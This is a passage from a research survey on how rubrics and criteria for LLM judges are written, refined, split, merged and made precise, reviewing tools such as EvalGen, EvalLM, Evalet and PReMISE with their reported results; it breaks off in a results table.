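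RubricRAG needs a stock of good rubrics for similar tasks. A developer working on a new kind of task won't have these, but may have pairs of outputs that people have ranked. *OpenRubrics* (2025) had a model compare the response people chose with the one they rejected and write criteria that accounted for the difference. It then kept only the criteria that led to the same preference as the human one. This ties the criteria to real human choices, but it can't reveal a quality that both responses share. If both explanations of the blue sky are accurate, the comparison gives no reason to write an Accuracy criterion, and a later model could fail on accuracy. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) generates synthetic pairs from a single question, so it doesn't need human rankings, but it also lacks their direct evidence of what people prefer.

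### How well models write criteria

Most of these methods ultimately rely on a model to write the criteria. How well models do this depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, to write criteria for four collections of dialogues, summaries and answers to instructions. The models usually wrote five to eight criteria for each collection. When they saw only the task description, between 67% and 92% of their distinct criteria, depending on the model, corresponded to one that people had used.

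That figure measures how many of the model's criteria have a human counterpart, but not how many of the human criteria the model missed. Broad names such as coherence are also easier to match than specific requirements. Match rates were lowest for summaries of biomedical papers, where two of the five models scored 50% or less when given only the task description.

Zhang and colleagues set a harder test in RubricBench. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses with a known human preference, selecting cases that were likely to mislead a judge. In many of them, the worse response was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. Judges then chose between the responses with no criteria, with criteria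 they had written themselves, or with the human criteria. Four of the seven judges scored as follows:

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Each of the seven judges scored between 22 and 28 percentage points higher with human criteria than with its own. Since the judge and the procedure stayed the same, the difference must come from the criteria. The gap is partly due to the choice of difficult pairs and would probably be smaller on ordinary ones. Newer models may also write better criteria, but the gap for Gemini 3 Pro was only about five points smaller than for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

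The models' criteria were often irrelevant. Five methods of generating them recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion. The method with the best recovery started from broad criteria that people had chosen. More computation did not help much. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many sets of criteria it generated, but reached 75% with two human criteria picked at random from each list.

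One request in the benchmark asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human criteria require the response to ask for the missing rate. The model-written criteria check the arithmetic, so they reward a response that assumes 3% and fail one that asks for the rate. The same weakness appeared in safety tasks, where judges were right more than 90% of the time with human criteria but only about 25% to 30% of the time with their own, because their own criteria did not say when a model should refuse.

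*GenRubric* (2026) reports a similar gap on less selective material. Eight models answered 700 questions in health, finance, law and research, and the researchers ranked the answers once with expert criteria and once with criteria written by Qwen3.5, a large open model. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues warn that model-written criteria may be worse than none. The overall results of RubricBench don't support this, since all seven judges did better with their own criteria than without any, although DeepSeek did slightly worse on safety. Chen and colleagues also warn against writing criteria once with one model and then using them with every judge, because Siro and colleagues found that models apply their own criteria fairly consistently but agree less with one another. A developer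 can reasonably let a model draft the first set, but a person should look for what is missing before anyone relies on the scores.

### Criteria drift

People tend to change even their own criteria once they start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after observing people use EvalGen, the researchers' tool for building automatic checks.

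A user of EvalGen starts with a prompt and a collection of outputs. The user can ask a model to suggest criteria, write them by hand, or grade at least five outputs before choosing any. For each criterion, a model then writes several candidate checks, either as computer code or as prompts for a judge. While it does so, the user marks outputs as good or bad with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen compares the candidates with these grades, using two measures. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that a check correctly fails, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that it wrongly fails. The tool combines them as

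alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

where C is coverage and F is the false failure rate. It keeps the best check for each criterion and shows the user a report on how well the checks match the grades.

Letting a person choose the criteria can catch more bad outputs with fewer checks. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses criteria automatically, on 100 product descriptions. At the same false failure rate, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. On medical transcripts the two systems caught the same share, but EvalGen used three checks instead of five.

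Nine practitioners then used the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud while the researchers watched. The standard task was to extract up to three well-known people or things from a tweet, excluding hashtags, and describe each in a sentence. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and the others chose criteria first. Eight of the nine were pleased that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted.

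Five of those eight still wanted to add criteria when grading revealed new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the outputs broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most names. A participant's feeling that a list is complete is therefore poor evidence that it is.

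Two participants interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one did not want the output to mention Nike at all, while the other accepted "Nike" without the hashtag symbol. Both received the same code, which looked for the symbol and so matched only the second participant's grades. The difference came to light because they had to decide how to grade actual outputs.

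One participant also twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Participants rated how well the final checks matched their grades on a scale from 1 to 7, giving an average of 3.8 and a range of 1 to 6. The researchers attribute the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria.

From these observations, Shankar and colleagues argue that people need criteria to grade outputs, but also need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. While grading, people may have to answer a question they had never considered, and their answer becomes part of the standard. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging some outputs. They also don't expect the criteria to settle over time, since a new model or a changed prompt will produce new kinds of output. They compare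 this to teachers updating a rubric as they discover common mistakes, and to courts, where new cases keep testing existing law.

The study shows that drift happens, but nine people in single sessions can't show that it is unavoidable. Some of the changes might not have needed outputs. A colleague who asked "What about a name inside a hashtag?" could have exposed the ambiguity before grading began. RubricBench shows how much people can settle in advance. Its annotators wrote their criteria without seeing any responses, and judges using those criteria reached 73% to 85% accuracy. But one case in the benchmark supports Shankar and colleagues. Two answers about drinking water met every human criterion, so the judge made up another one to choose between them. An annotator who had read both answers would have known that the criteria couldn't separate them.

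### Drift or overfitting?

Criteria that change in response to outputs may fit those outputs too closely. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training data and then does badly on new data. In their study, the criteria of experts, lay users and models became more alike after everyone saw the same three outputs, often because the criteria described features those outputs already had. For example, after seeing an output that began by saying a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian required responses to say right away whether a food is ideal, which may be good advice but was not among the dietitian's earlier criteria.

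The language models mostly wrote criteria describing what was in the outputs, whereas experts and lay users also wrote criteria about what was missing or wrong. For example, when an output recommended potentially harmful diets, a dietitian added a criterion that excluded the paleo diet and carb cycling, but the models did not flag the problem. A model that bases its criteria on a flawed output can end up requiring the flaw.

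The usual safeguard is to have experts write criteria before they see any outputs, then review outputs for errors and omissions. Szymanski and colleagues recommend this order, with language models also contributing, but only at the first stage. They are less worried about lay users, who mainly contribute their reactions to how a response reads. The developer can compare later changes with the first list. The researchers have not yet tried the full procedure.

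A wider range of outputs also makes it less likely that one model's habits will shape the criteria. One EvalGen participant thought the tool should make everyone review at least 20 examples first. Zhang and colleagues wrote their criteria without seeing responses, then spot-checked some of them on responses they had held back. Shankar and colleagues accept that criteria depend on the outputs and propose that people keep grading new outputs, revise the criteria when necessary and reconsider their earlier grades. This gives the developer a chance to notice overfitting to the first batch, but doesn't prevent it. Neither the EvalGen study nor the staged-workflow study measured whether revised criteria worked better on outputs the graders had not seen, so how much drift improves a set of criteria is still unknown.

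A change to a criterion is often better judged by its reason than by its timing. Suppose the developer reads 20 explanations of the blue sky and finds two that tell the child to look towards the sun. A new criterion against dangerous suggestions would be justified whatever the next model writes. If all 20 explanations use the word "molecule" and the developer relaxes Simple Words to let them pass, the scores will rise, but five-year-olds won't understand the explanations any better.

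## A tool that suggests refining, merging and splitting

A developer may notice that a criterion is faulty without knowing how to fix it. Before building EvalLM, Kim and colleagues interviewed eight people who write prompts for new applications. Five added criteria after looking at outputs, and four found it hard to define success on a subjective criterion. EvalLM therefore has a criteria reviewer as well as a judge. The reviewer is a language model that suggests three kinds of revision to the developer's criteria: refining a criterion by rewording it, merging criteria that overlap, and splitting a criterion that is too broad.

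The reviewer runs when the developer asks for it, or automatically if the criteria haven't changed for a while. Its suggestions appear under the criterion they concern. Clicking a suggestion adds the new criterion to the set, and the developer can then delete the old one.

### Three prompts for three faults

Refining, merging and splitting each have their own prompt. All three prompts give the model the task instruction and the whole criteria set. The model has to pick out the faulty criteria and explain what is wrong with them before writing new ones.

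| Revision | What counts as a fault | What the model should write |
|---|---|---|
| Refine | The criterion describes a general quality with no particular bearing on the task, or its description is confusing | A reworded version, which may add detail but should not lose any |
| Merge | Parts of two or more criteria measure the same feature | One new criterion for the shared part, without making it too broad |
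| Split | One criterion covers several distinct and possibly unrelated qualities | Several specific criteria that do not overlap |

Kim and colleagues kept the prompts separate because the same criterion may need more than one revision, and they wanted users to choose. For example, the developer could refine engagingness by explaining what holds a five-year-old's interest, or split it into separate criteria for comparisons, questions and stories.

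The prompts all require concise names and clear descriptions, as in a well-made questionnaire. They also let the model return an empty list. Kim and colleagues included this option because language models tend to follow instructions too readily. A model asked to find faults will probably report some even if there are none.

According to the paper, another shared rule is that revisions neither add nor remove information. But the printed prompt for refining allows the model to "add more details", and the one for splitting doesn't mention the rule. This rule would be hard to keep when refining, because making a vague criterion specific usually means deciding something its author left open. For example, "Holds a child's interest" could become "compares the science to something the child knows", even though the developer never said that comparisons mattered.

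When the model merges two criteria, it combines only the overlapping parts and doesn't rewrite what is left of the originals. For example, Simple Words and Child-Friendly Language both cover vocabulary, and Child-Friendly Language might also cover a friendly tone. If the developer accepts a merged criterion about vocabulary and deletes both originals, the set no longer covers tone. If the developer keeps the originals, three criteria measure vocabulary.

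### What the tool borrows from questionnaires

The reviewer takes the place of the outside judges who criticise a draft questionnaire. Merging comes from item reduction, in which questionnaire designers remove questions that add little to the others. Splitting comes from studies that found human graders were more accurate with fine-grained criteria.

In item reduction, designers normally give the questions to a trial group and look for those whose answers correlate. EvalLM's reviewer is given no outputs or scores, so it can only judge whether two descriptions are similar. It could not detect two criteria that have very different descriptions but give almost the same scores.

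Other parts of EvalLM can expose faults that the reviewer misses, including faults in criteria it suggested. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented user, Emily, who is writing prompts for examples that explain science to young children. The reviewer suggests splitting her criterion "Familiarity" into "Language Simplicity" and "Relatability", and she agrees. She then has GPT-4 and ChatGPT grade 40 samples, and their judgments on Language Simplicity often differ. GPT-4's explanations show that it is also assessing sentence complexity. Emily wanted to assess only vocabulary, so she changes the criterion to "Simple Vocabulary".

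### Three suggestions that people accepted

Participants in a user study accepted the following suggestions (descriptions shortened). The refined criterion comes from a task about finding new angles on a news story, and the others come from one about explaining science to a young child.

| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refine | Explainability: explains an angle in detail | Clarity of Explanation: explains each angle clearly and in detail, so the user sees why and how it offers another view of the story |
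| Merge | Child-Friendly Language: is readable for a young child, with suitable vocabulary and sentence structure; Child-Friendly Understandability: a young child could understand it, with suitable vocabulary and sentence structure | Child-Friendly Communication: uses vocabulary and sentence structure suited to a young child's comprehension |
| Split | Engagingness: is engaging, so that a young child can understand the concept | Simplicity: uses simple language and concepts; Creativity: has creative elements, such as analogies or stories, that make the concept interesting |

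The merge is the easiest to defend because both original criteria contain the same sentence about vocabulary and sentence structure, so a text full of long words would lose points twice. The merged criterion is slightly narrower, though. "Blue light has short waves" uses easy words in a short sentence, but a child who has only seen waves at the beach may not understand it. "Understandability" could have covered that problem, whereas the merged description directs the judge to the wording.

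The split separates two qualities that can easily occur independently, since a child may love a story and learn nothing from it. The participant who accepted it had not distinguished them before. In the developer's set, however, the new Simplicity criterion would overlap with Simple Words. The split prompt includes an instruction to keep the new criteria distinct from one another, but not from the rest of the set, so a split can produce a criterion that needs to be merged with an existing one.

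The suggestion made the criterion more specific and better suited to the task, but also less atomic, because it now requires clarity as well as detail. A detailed but confusing explanation would have met the original criterion and would only half meet the refined one.

### A test on 19 requests

To find out whether revised criteria bring a judge closer to people, Kim and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 requests with pairs of chatbot answers. Between one and three people had voted on each pair. The researchers chose 19 writing and role-playing requests, where quality is most subjective, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in three ways:

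- Overall quality: the judge gave one verdict on which answer was better.
- General criteria: a model chose the three most relevant criteria from a published list of 12, and the judge compared the answers on each.
- Specific criteria: the reviewer split and refined those same three criteria, and the researchers accepted every suggestion.

With several criteria, the answer that won on most of them won the comparison. The researchers measured how often the judge's choice matched the majority human vote. When there was no majority, they used the share of voters who agreed with the judge. They also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

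| What the judge used | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A single overall verdict | 0.699 | 0.430 |
| Three general criteria | 0.639 | 0.420 |
| The same criteria, split and refined | 0.713 | 0.485 |

Splitting and refining criteria raised agreement by 7.4 percentage points over the general criteria, but by only 1.4 points over a single overall verdict, a difference that could easily be chance with 19 requests. The general criteria had the lowest agreement, so badly fitting criteria seem to have been worse than none.

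Kim and colleagues note that kappa between two randomly chosen people was 0.496, hardly more than the judge's 0.485. The comparison slightly favors the judge, because its score measures agreement with a majority, which evens out individual differences, while the human figure measures agreement between two individuals.

The researchers applied splitting and refining together, so the test can't show which revision helped. They did not test merging. The number of criteria also rose. In a sample of 38 comparisons, the judge gave 194 verdicts on specific criteria, or about five per comparison instead of three. Part of the gain may come from having more votes to count, since three criteria can leave two answers level, with one win each and a tie.

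All the criteria counted equally, and Kim and colleagues found cases where this was a mistake. Avoiding a wrong medical diagnosis, for example, matters more than readability. Splitting can make the problem worse, because a quality divided into three criteria counts three times.

Two annotators also checked the explanations behind the 194 verdicts. The judge kept to the criterion in 84.2% of cases. In the rest, it often compared the answers' level of detail, which the criterion didn't ask about. These criteria had already gone through the reviewer, so clearer and narrower wording had not fully stopped the judge from grading other qualities.

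### Twelve people, with and without help

In the user study, 12 people with experience writing prompts spent 35 minutes on each of the two tasks above. They used the full tool for one task and a version without the judge or the reviewer for the other, where they graded outputs by hand. The researchers asked them to finish with criteria that were comprehensive, distinct and clear, and to rate the result from 1 to 7.

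Participants rated their criteria as clearer with the full tool, at 6.42 on average against 4.92 without it. Their ratings for comprehensiveness rose from 4.75 to 6.00, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Ratings for distinctness did not rise significantly, although the reviewer has a prompt specifically for overlap. The sets were about the same size, averaging 4.25 criteria with the full tool and 4.00 without it.

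Participants took at least one suggestion from 31.3% of the reviews, and 78.6% of their final criteria had gone through a suggested revision. The reviewer ran repeatedly, so a participant could ignore most reviews and still revise nearly every criterion at some point. Many of these criteria came from EvalLM's dictionary of criteria from earlier research. Participants edited 75.8% of the dictionary criteria they kept when using the full tool, compared with 17.4% without it.

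A participant's acceptance of a revision is weak evidence that the revision was good. A fluent, longer description can look like an improvement to someone who has a few minutes left, and nobody outside the study rated the criteria. The full tool also included the judge, and participants could have noticed unclear criteria by reading its explanations, so the judge as well as the reviewer may have contributed to the clearer criteria.

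The abstract says that participants reached satisfactory prompts with 59% fewer revisions. But the reported averages are 5.00 prompts tested with the full tool and 8.42 without it, which is 41% fewer; 5.00 is about 59% of 8.42. The abstract's figure covers only changes to prompts, while changes to criteria rose from 13.33 to 22.67 per person.

### Later tools: asking the user and showing examples

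EvalLM's reviewer offers a single rewording of an unclear criterion, so it chooses an interpretation for the user. *CoPrompter* (Joshi, Shahid and colleagues, 2024) presents the user with several interpretations. The tool starts from the instructions in a prompt, divides them into single requirements and turns each one into a question. For example, "a bullet list of three takeaways with actionable advice" becomes one question about the list and another about the advice. Much of the splitting therefore happens before there are any criteria to revise.

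CoPrompter then labels each question as objective or subjective. For each subjective question, it suggests different readings, each with a good and a bad example. For example, "easy to remember" could mean using simple language or including a memory aid, such as the "50/30/20 rule" for dividing income between needs, wants and savings. The user picks a reading and edits the question to match. Users have to find and delete redundant questions themselves.

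Eight prompt engineers tried the tool with sets of 12 to 20 instructions. None edited the wording of a question on their first pass through the list, but seeing the instructions in separate pieces helped them notice requirements that were missing or out of date. The study had no comparison group, and participants compared the tool with their usual methods from memory.

People may also know that an output is bad without being able to write the criterion it fails. Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues (2025) built *MetricMate*, a tool for users who have trouble putting their standards into words. In preparation, they asked six people to write criteria for a chatbot that collects information from hospital patients. One participant objected to a reply containing "it sucks" but could not immediately say what rule it broke. Participants also disagreed about what was good. One wanted the chatbot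 to skip remarks such as "I am sorry you are not feeling well", while two others valued them as signs of empathy.

MetricMate lets users sort outputs into groups and then suggests criteria that might explain the grouping. It also breaks a broad criterion into narrower checks, an idea its designers took from software testing. For instance, it can break "friendliness" into "the use of greetings" and "friendly tone", though the latter is hardly more precise than "friendliness". A split in EvalLM replaces the original criterion, but MetricMate keeps it above its parts, which makes it easier to remember what the checks are for. For each check, the user sees some outputs that pass and some that fail, and can correct the check if those results look wrong.

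### Splitting after seeing what the judge counted

Several of EvalLM's developers went on to build Evalet, which shows the passages behind each score (Kim, Lee and colleagues, *EVALET*, 2026). The judge extracts the fragments that bear on a criterion, labels what each fragment does, and rates it as positive or negative. The score is the share of positive fragments. In one example, a text explaining T cells, a type of immune cell, to a young child describes the cells as "shooting their special microscopic guns". The judge labels this as personification under Engagement and as war imagery under Age Appropriateness.

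Evalet groups similar fragments from many outputs, which can reveal that a criterion covers more than its author realised. In the paper's example, an invented developer is grading advertisements for creativity and finds a group of fragments about wordplay, in which the judge rated one metaphor well and another poorly. She decides to make wordplay a separate criterion, marks those fragments as examples to exclude from creativity, and runs the judge again. The new results for creativity contain no similar fragments. EvalLM's reviewer might have suggested the same split from the criterion's description, but Evalet lets the developer see which fragments the judge counted towards creativity.

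In a study with ten practitioners, this view helped participants find more problems with the judge's evaluations, an average of 3.40 compared with 2.30 when they saw only an overall score and explanation. It did not consistently help them correct the problems. The researchers gave participants two known faults per task, one of which was a quality that didn't belong in the criterion, and then checked the revised criteria on new test cases. The success rate for advertisements was 77.0% with fragments and 72.7% without, but for horror stories it was 24.9% with fragments and 37.7% without.

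All ten people used both versions, but only five did each task with each version, so these differences are uncertain. Kim and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the poor result on horror stories. In Evalet, users had to add a whole fragment as an example, sometimes several sentences long, when the fault was probably in one short phrase. In the other version, they could select only the phrase.

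All of these tools are designed as if one person decides what a criterion should mean. For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had evaluated language models in teams, and found that someone usually had the final say. One participant described requirements being left out of the final version because colleagues "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". MultEval lets several people propose changes to a criterion, attach outputs as evidence and see where they disagree. It also keeps the history of proposals, so people who join the team later can see why a criterion changed.

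### Leaving the revisions to a model

Individual approval isn't practical when thousands of questions each have their own criteria. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTER*, automate the whole process for criteria used in training models on mathematics and medicine. Experts first write a general framework, with 103 criteria for mathematics and 50 for medicine. Models then select the relevant ones for each question and adapt them to it. Another prompt, the auditor, sorts the results into three groups:

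- Keep: the criterion is clear, relevant and atomic, and doesn't overlap with another.
- Modify: it has the right aim, but is ambiguous, combines several points or overlaps slightly.
- Delete: it is generic, irrelevant or wholly redundant.

The auditor also looks for criteria that a response could meet through length or formatting alone. A final prompt, the refiner, carries out the changes. It can merge two overlapping criteria or keep both and reword them so that they test different things. Keeping both avoids the gap that EvalLM's merging can leave, because each criterion still covers its own part of the quality. Deletion is also new, since EvalLM's reviewer can reword a useless criterion but never suggests removing it.

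On 5,000 mathematics questions, the refiner left only 7.0% of the criteria sets unchanged. It deleted at least one criterion from 61.4% of the sets and modified at least one in 82.4%, and the average number of criteria per question fell from 4.82 to 4.09. The auditor reported 5,424 cases of overlap, compared with 1,439 concerning length or formatting and 456 concerning ambiguity. The model that compiled the criteria already had instructions to make them independent, so either models often fail at this or the auditor reports overlap too readily, and the counts alone don't show which.

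Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B separately with the criteria from before and after this stage. The revised criteria raised scores by 2.4 to 5.0 points on all three mathematics benchmarks and on a set of 500 HealthBench questions. This is more direct evidence of a benefit than user ratings, particularly in mathematics, where answers can be checked. But each score comes from a single training run, and the comparison combines deleting, merging and rewording, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

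People still revise APTER's general framework between training runs, and one of the paper's constructed examples suggests why they may need to. A recipe uses three cups of flour for every two of sugar, and the question is how much sugar goes with nine cups of flour. The response multiplies both amounts by three and correctly answers six cups, but it fails a criterion that requires at least three calculation steps. An expert rewrites the criterion to require enough reasoning to check the answer. The original criterion was specific, atomic and easy to apply. An auditor that sees only the question and the criteria could well have marked it "keep", because the fault becomes obvious only when a good answer fails.

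## Making a vague criterion precise

A criterion is vague if two careful graders can read it differently. The developer's Engagingness criterion is vague because one grader may look for a story and another for a question to the child.

Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, asked 15 practitioners at IBM to write criteria for a judge. One task was to grade whether an email about an office Christmas party was inclusive, and participants interpreted the word differently. Some required the email to mention every culture's holidays, while others required it to mention no particular culture. An email listing Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali would pass the first version and fail the second. One participant took "inclusive" to be about money and checked that the gift exchange stayed within a $40 budget.

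Graders can also disagree when a criterion is clear. Suppose two graders are looking for a comparison with something familiar and both find the bouncy ball, but one thinks a five-year-old would love it and the other thinks it is dull. Rewording the criterion won't help, because they disagree about the explanation itself. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), ambiguous criteria and principled disagreement can both leave a text with several correct ratings. People and LLM judges also resolve ambiguity differently when they must pick one rating, so a mismatch between them isn't always the judge's mistake.

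Missing information is another cause of disagreement between graders. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when a case lacked information that could have reduced the uncertainty. Genuine medical ambiguity made no measurable difference. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation was specific to the individual case. A clearer criterion can therefore remove only part of the disagreement.

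### Measuring vagueness with concrete cases

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure the ambiguity of rules and policies by how people apply them. They pair each rule with concrete cases and ask several raters two questions: does the rule permit this case, and does it prohibit it? For a criterion, the questions would be whether a text satisfies it and whether the text fails it. A rater who answers "yes" and "no" counts as 1, one who answers "no" and "yes" counts as 0, and one who answers "no" to both counts as 0.5. If x̄ is the average over all raters, their disagreement on the case is

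d = 4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄)

The result is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when the raters split evenly. The ambiguity score is the average of d over all cases.

Suppose five graders apply Engagingness to an explanation with a charming story but no question for the child. If three pass it and two fail it, x̄ is 0.6 and d is 0.96. If all five are unsure, x̄ is 0.5 and d is 1. The two values of d are nearly the same, but Dong and colleagues can split d into the part due to each grader's own uncertainty and the part due to differences between graders. The 0.96 comes entirely from differences between graders, and the 1 entirely from their uncertainty. The developer can't tell from either figure whether the graders differ over the wording or over the explanation, and so still has to ask for their reasons.

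Asking a model directly how ambiguous a text is seems less reliable. Dong and colleagues built a test set of policies that sounded decisive but led to disagreement, and others that sounded vague but led to agreement. Scores based on how a language model, acting as the raters, judged specific cases separated the two kinds correctly, but a model's direct ratings did not. Similarly, "The explanation must fully engage the child at all times" sounds firmer than the developer's version but is just as vague. EvalLM's reviewer could misjudge such a criterion too, because it reads only the task and the descriptions when it looks for confusing criteria.

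### Signs of vagueness in a judge's grading

A developer can look for the same disagreement among several judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges agreed much less on criteria that need interpretation, such as cultural sensitivity, although each judge was reasonably consistent with itself. Running one judge twice is a weak test because it may apply the same reading both times.

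Another test is to paraphrase the criterion and grade the same texts again. If "holds a child's interest" and "keeps a child's attention" produce different rankings, the judge's reading depends on incidental wording. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking and repairing criteria, measures this with a rank correlation, where 1 means the order of the scores didn't change. The test can miss vagueness, however. The most stable set of criteria in the paper's comparison, at 0.70, consisted of four broad ones such as helpfulness and clarity. Judges may apply a fixed idea of helpfulness however the developer phrases it.

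The judge's explanations may also mention things that the criterion does not. An EvalAssist participant complained that the judge was "opinionated" and "didn't enforce my criteria". One precaution is to tell the judge to consider only the listed criteria and ignore its own opinions and outside knowledge, as the judge prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) does. This instruction suits a criterion that contains everything the judge needs, but a judge that followed it strictly could not grade Accuracy unless the description gave the real cause of the blue sky.

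A judge sometimes gives the wrong verdict even though its explanation is correct. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. While preparing the experiment in *Agreement Without Alignment*, the researchers found that two judges passed a response made up entirely of requests for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained why the response should fail, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave no explanation, so its reason is unknown. Rewriting the criterion as a penalty, "asks the user for more information", would remove the "not" that probably caused the wrong verdicts.

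### The edits, one by one

Roy and colleagues limit the model that repairs criteria to seven kinds of edit, so that it can't quietly broaden a criterion. One is splitting. The table shows five of the others applied to Engagingness, each starting from the wording "The explanation holds a child's interest."

| Edit | Problem | Wording after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Replace abstract words with observable ones | Graders look for different things | The explanation connects the science to something a five-year-old has seen or done, or gives the child something to guess, imagine or try. |
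| State when the criterion applies | The criterion affects texts it doesn't suit | Skip this criterion if the child asked whether something is safe. Otherwise, the explanation holds a child's interest. |
| Name what earns no credit | The judge rewards surface features | The explanation holds a child's interest. Do not reward exclamation marks, emoji or praise such as "Great question!" |
| Cap the score | A text scores well despite a serious fault | The explanation holds a child's interest. Give at most 2 out of 5 if the story or comparison has nothing to do with the science. |
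| Add examples at the boundary | Graders draw the line in different places | The explanation holds a child's interest. "Blue light bounces about like a ball in a room full of chairs" counts. "Light is like magic!" does not. |

One way to make a criterion precise is to describe something observable in the response. Roy and colleagues give the example of replacing "shows good reasoning ability" with a description of what the response does, such as identifying its assumptions and deriving the intermediate steps. In the EvalAssist study, making a definition more specific was the most common change, at 37% of the refinements participants made when the judge graded one output at a time. One participant added that an inclusive email should use words such as "holiday" and "festive".

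Under the new description of Engagingness, a joke gets no credit, though it might have under the old one. This kind of edit can also make a criterion too specific. Some EvalAssist participants wrote criteria that suited only the article in front of them, including one that required summaries to mention a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with its price and date. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people a variety of tasks and outputs while they revise their criteria.

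The wording of a criterion should make clear when it applies. A criterion that rewards storytelling shouldn't apply when a child asks "Can I look at the sun?", because the child needs a quick "no" and a story would delay it. In PReMISE's example, a criterion about complete code gives a score of 0 if nobody asked for code. This does no harm when the judge compares two responses to the same request, since both receive the 0. But it would unfairly lower an average over different requests, so skipping the criterion is safer there.

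Evaluators can make a criterion more precise by specifying what does not meet it. Roy and colleagues refine a criterion about good structure by giving no credit for bullet lists and headings that contribute no meaning. An EvalAssist participant refined a criterion for accurate and concise summaries by ruling out invented data.

**Caps.** PReMISE's example limits a score for factual accuracy to 2 out of 5 if the response makes any verifiably false claim. A related edit on the same list limits the total instead, so that good scores on other criteria can't make up for a failure on the essential one. With equal weights, the false explanation about the mirror beat the true one by 6.5 to 5.75. Limiting the total to 4 whenever Accuracy was below 5 out of 10 would make the true explanation win without changing the weights. Caps can also make criteria overlap. If a false statement capped Engagingness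 as well, a text would lose points for the same error on two criteria.

Examples are most useful for borderline cases, since graders already agree on the obvious ones. PReMISE uses examples of things that judges mistake for the quality being graded, such as listing technical terms without applying them, which does not count as expertise. The results in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* support adding representative examples, but also suggest that a more complex rubric tends to lower an automated grader's agreement with people.

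Combining all these edits could make a criterion long. Roy and colleagues therefore limit each one to 150 words, with no more than 60 for the main definition and at most two clauses on what earns no credit. They also forbid examples tied to one topic, because their criteria must work for many requests. The bouncy ball example works if the developer grades only explanations of why the sky is blue, but a criterion for all of science would need a more general example.

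Participants in the EvalAssist study sometimes reached agreement with the judge in ways other than editing the criterion. In 18% of the refinements for single outputs, they switched to another judge model. The judge's explanations also persuaded some participants to change the grades they had expected, and one said the judge had been more accurate than they were on their own criterion. The judge may sometimes have been right, but agreement reached in these ways doesn't show that the wording improved.

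### Clarifying a criterion without human grades

Disagreement between judges is easy to measure, so a developer might use it to fix criteria automatically. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested this with five judges from three companies, using the following procedure for each criterion.

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, divided the description into separate clauses. HealthBench's criteria were already narrow enough to use unchanged.
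2. The judges applied every clause to a fifth of the texts and gave short reasons.
3. A program counted how often each of the ten possible pairs of judges gave different verdicts on a clause. It selected the most contested clauses, up to half of those in the criterion and never more than five.
4. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, after reading the texts that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it added examples that all five judges had passed or failed.
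5. The judges graded the remaining texts with the original and the edited descriptions.

Nobody used human grades to choose or rewrite a clause. As a control, the editor also rewrote an equal number of randomly chosen clauses that the program had not selected, because almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, even if it doesn't address the contested points.

The researchers used 400 news summaries from SummEval, 1,000 graded items from HealthBench and 360 chatbot replies from TopicalChat. They measured agreement between the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. To measure agreement with people, they compared the five judges' combined score with expert ratings, physicians' majority verdicts or annotators' ratings, depending on the collection. The statistic used for this comparison also varied by collection, so the sizes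 of the changes in the third column can't be compared across rows.

| Collection | Change in agreement between judges | Change in agreement with people | Agreement between judges, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | −0.007 | +0.074 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 | +0.003 |
| TopicalChat | +0.027 | +0.005 | +0.007 |

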